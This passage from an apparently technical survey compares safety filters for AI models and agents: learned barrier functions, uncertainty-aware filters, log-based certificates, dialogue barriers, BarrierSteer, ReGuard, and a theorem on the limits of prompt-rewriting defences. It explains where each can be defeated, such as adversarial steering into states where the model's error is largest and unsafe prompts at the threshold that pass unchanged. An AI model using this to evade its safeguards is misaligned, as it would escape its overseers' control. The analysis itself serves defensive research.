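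If the designers know that ĥ is never wrong by more than 2, they can require ĥ(s) ≥ 2, and the agent stops at 12 as it should. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a similar 2025 proof for robots that plan with a learned model. In that proof, the true system stays safe if the barrier keeps a margin proportional to the model's error. This still requires a bound on the error in the states an opponent would look for, where it is likely to be largest.

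No margin helps when the filter's summary lacks the information needed to distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, because the filter must then allow both or block both. For example, a nurse and a person planning harm may send the same messages about overdoses, so a barrier computed from the text alone must treat them alike.

Optimistic errors do the most damage. *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains that a learned model may predict harmless outcomes for dangerous actions, which delays the filter's intervention when it is most needed. The paper makes the filter more cautious after the model's recent predictions have been wrong. This helps if errors grow gradually, but an opponent may lead the system into a state where the first large error can't be undone. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) instead treats unfamiliar states as unsafe.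 That worked in robot tasks, though without a formal guarantee of zero failures. Almost every long conversation is unfamiliar, however, so the same method would treat almost all of them as unsafe.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead estimates risk from an agent's logs of what its tools did. It uses the logs to build a filter that limits the probability of irreversible harm within a task of bounded length. The limit holds at a chosen confidence level for any agent that obeys the filter, including one the designers never tested. It presumably stops holding if the tools start behaving differently than they did in the logs.

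| Method | What its guarantee covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact barrier function | The true system | Designers know h and the effect of every step |
| Learned barrier with an error margin | The true system | The margin is large enough for the model's actual error |
| Certificate from logs | The true system, up to a stated risk | The logs represent future behaviour |
| Dialogue barrier | The learned model of the conversation | The training attacks are the worst possible |
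| BarrierSteer | The learned barriers on activations | Each short step follows a simple approximation |
| ReGuard | Nothing once V is only an estimate | None |

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit that applies even to a defence with perfect knowledge. It concerns a defence D that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. A function f measures how unsafe the model's answer to a prompt would be, and answers below a threshold τ count as safe. The theorem assumes that f varies continuously, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't fall into separate pieces. Under these assumptions, D can't have all three of these properties:

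- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility by leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt gets a safe answer.

A line of prompts from 0 to 1 shows why, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defence must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because the defence is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not below the threshold. The general proof, which the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean, uses the same argument.

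The multi-turn theorem extends this to a conversation of T turns. If f_t and D_t meet the assumptions at every turn t, then every turn has some prompt z_t with f_t(z_t) = τ that D_t leaves unchanged. Both functions may depend on the whole history. The proof applies the single-turn result at each turn, so it doesn't show that earlier turns make later ones easier to attack, though steering may help an attacker reach such a prompt.

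That gap may be harmless, because the prompt z_t only reaches the threshold τ, and a designer can set τ low enough that answers at the threshold do no damage. A stronger theorem shows that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, but only if f rises steeply enough compared with the defence's ability to reduce it. In a test on GPT-3.5-turbo, the theorem predicted that three grid cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. However, the defence in that test was a weak attempt to make prompts safe, since it moved them at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest.

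The theorem doesn't cover defences that refuse prompts, because refusing breaks continuity. On the line from 0 to 1, for example, a defence can leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0, which is safe. Real prompts are also finite strings of text. For these, Bhatt and colleagues prove only that a complete defence that preserves safe prompts must map some different prompts to the same one, as a defence does when it gives many harmful requests the same refusal. They state that their result doesn't rule out filters that reject prompts, checks on the model's output, safety training or human review. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the dialogue barrier, which blocks messages, or to ReGuard and BarrierSteer, which change actions and activations. The failures of these three methods come from errors in what they learned.

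Restricting an agent's permissions also falls outside the theorem, because it removes possible steps instead of rewriting prompts. An agent without access to external email can't send customer data that way, even if the conversation has led it to try. Similarly, removing the move from 12 to 13 in the number example keeps the agent safe without any estimate of h. But the designers have to identify the dangerous step in advance, and blocking it also blocks its legitimate uses.
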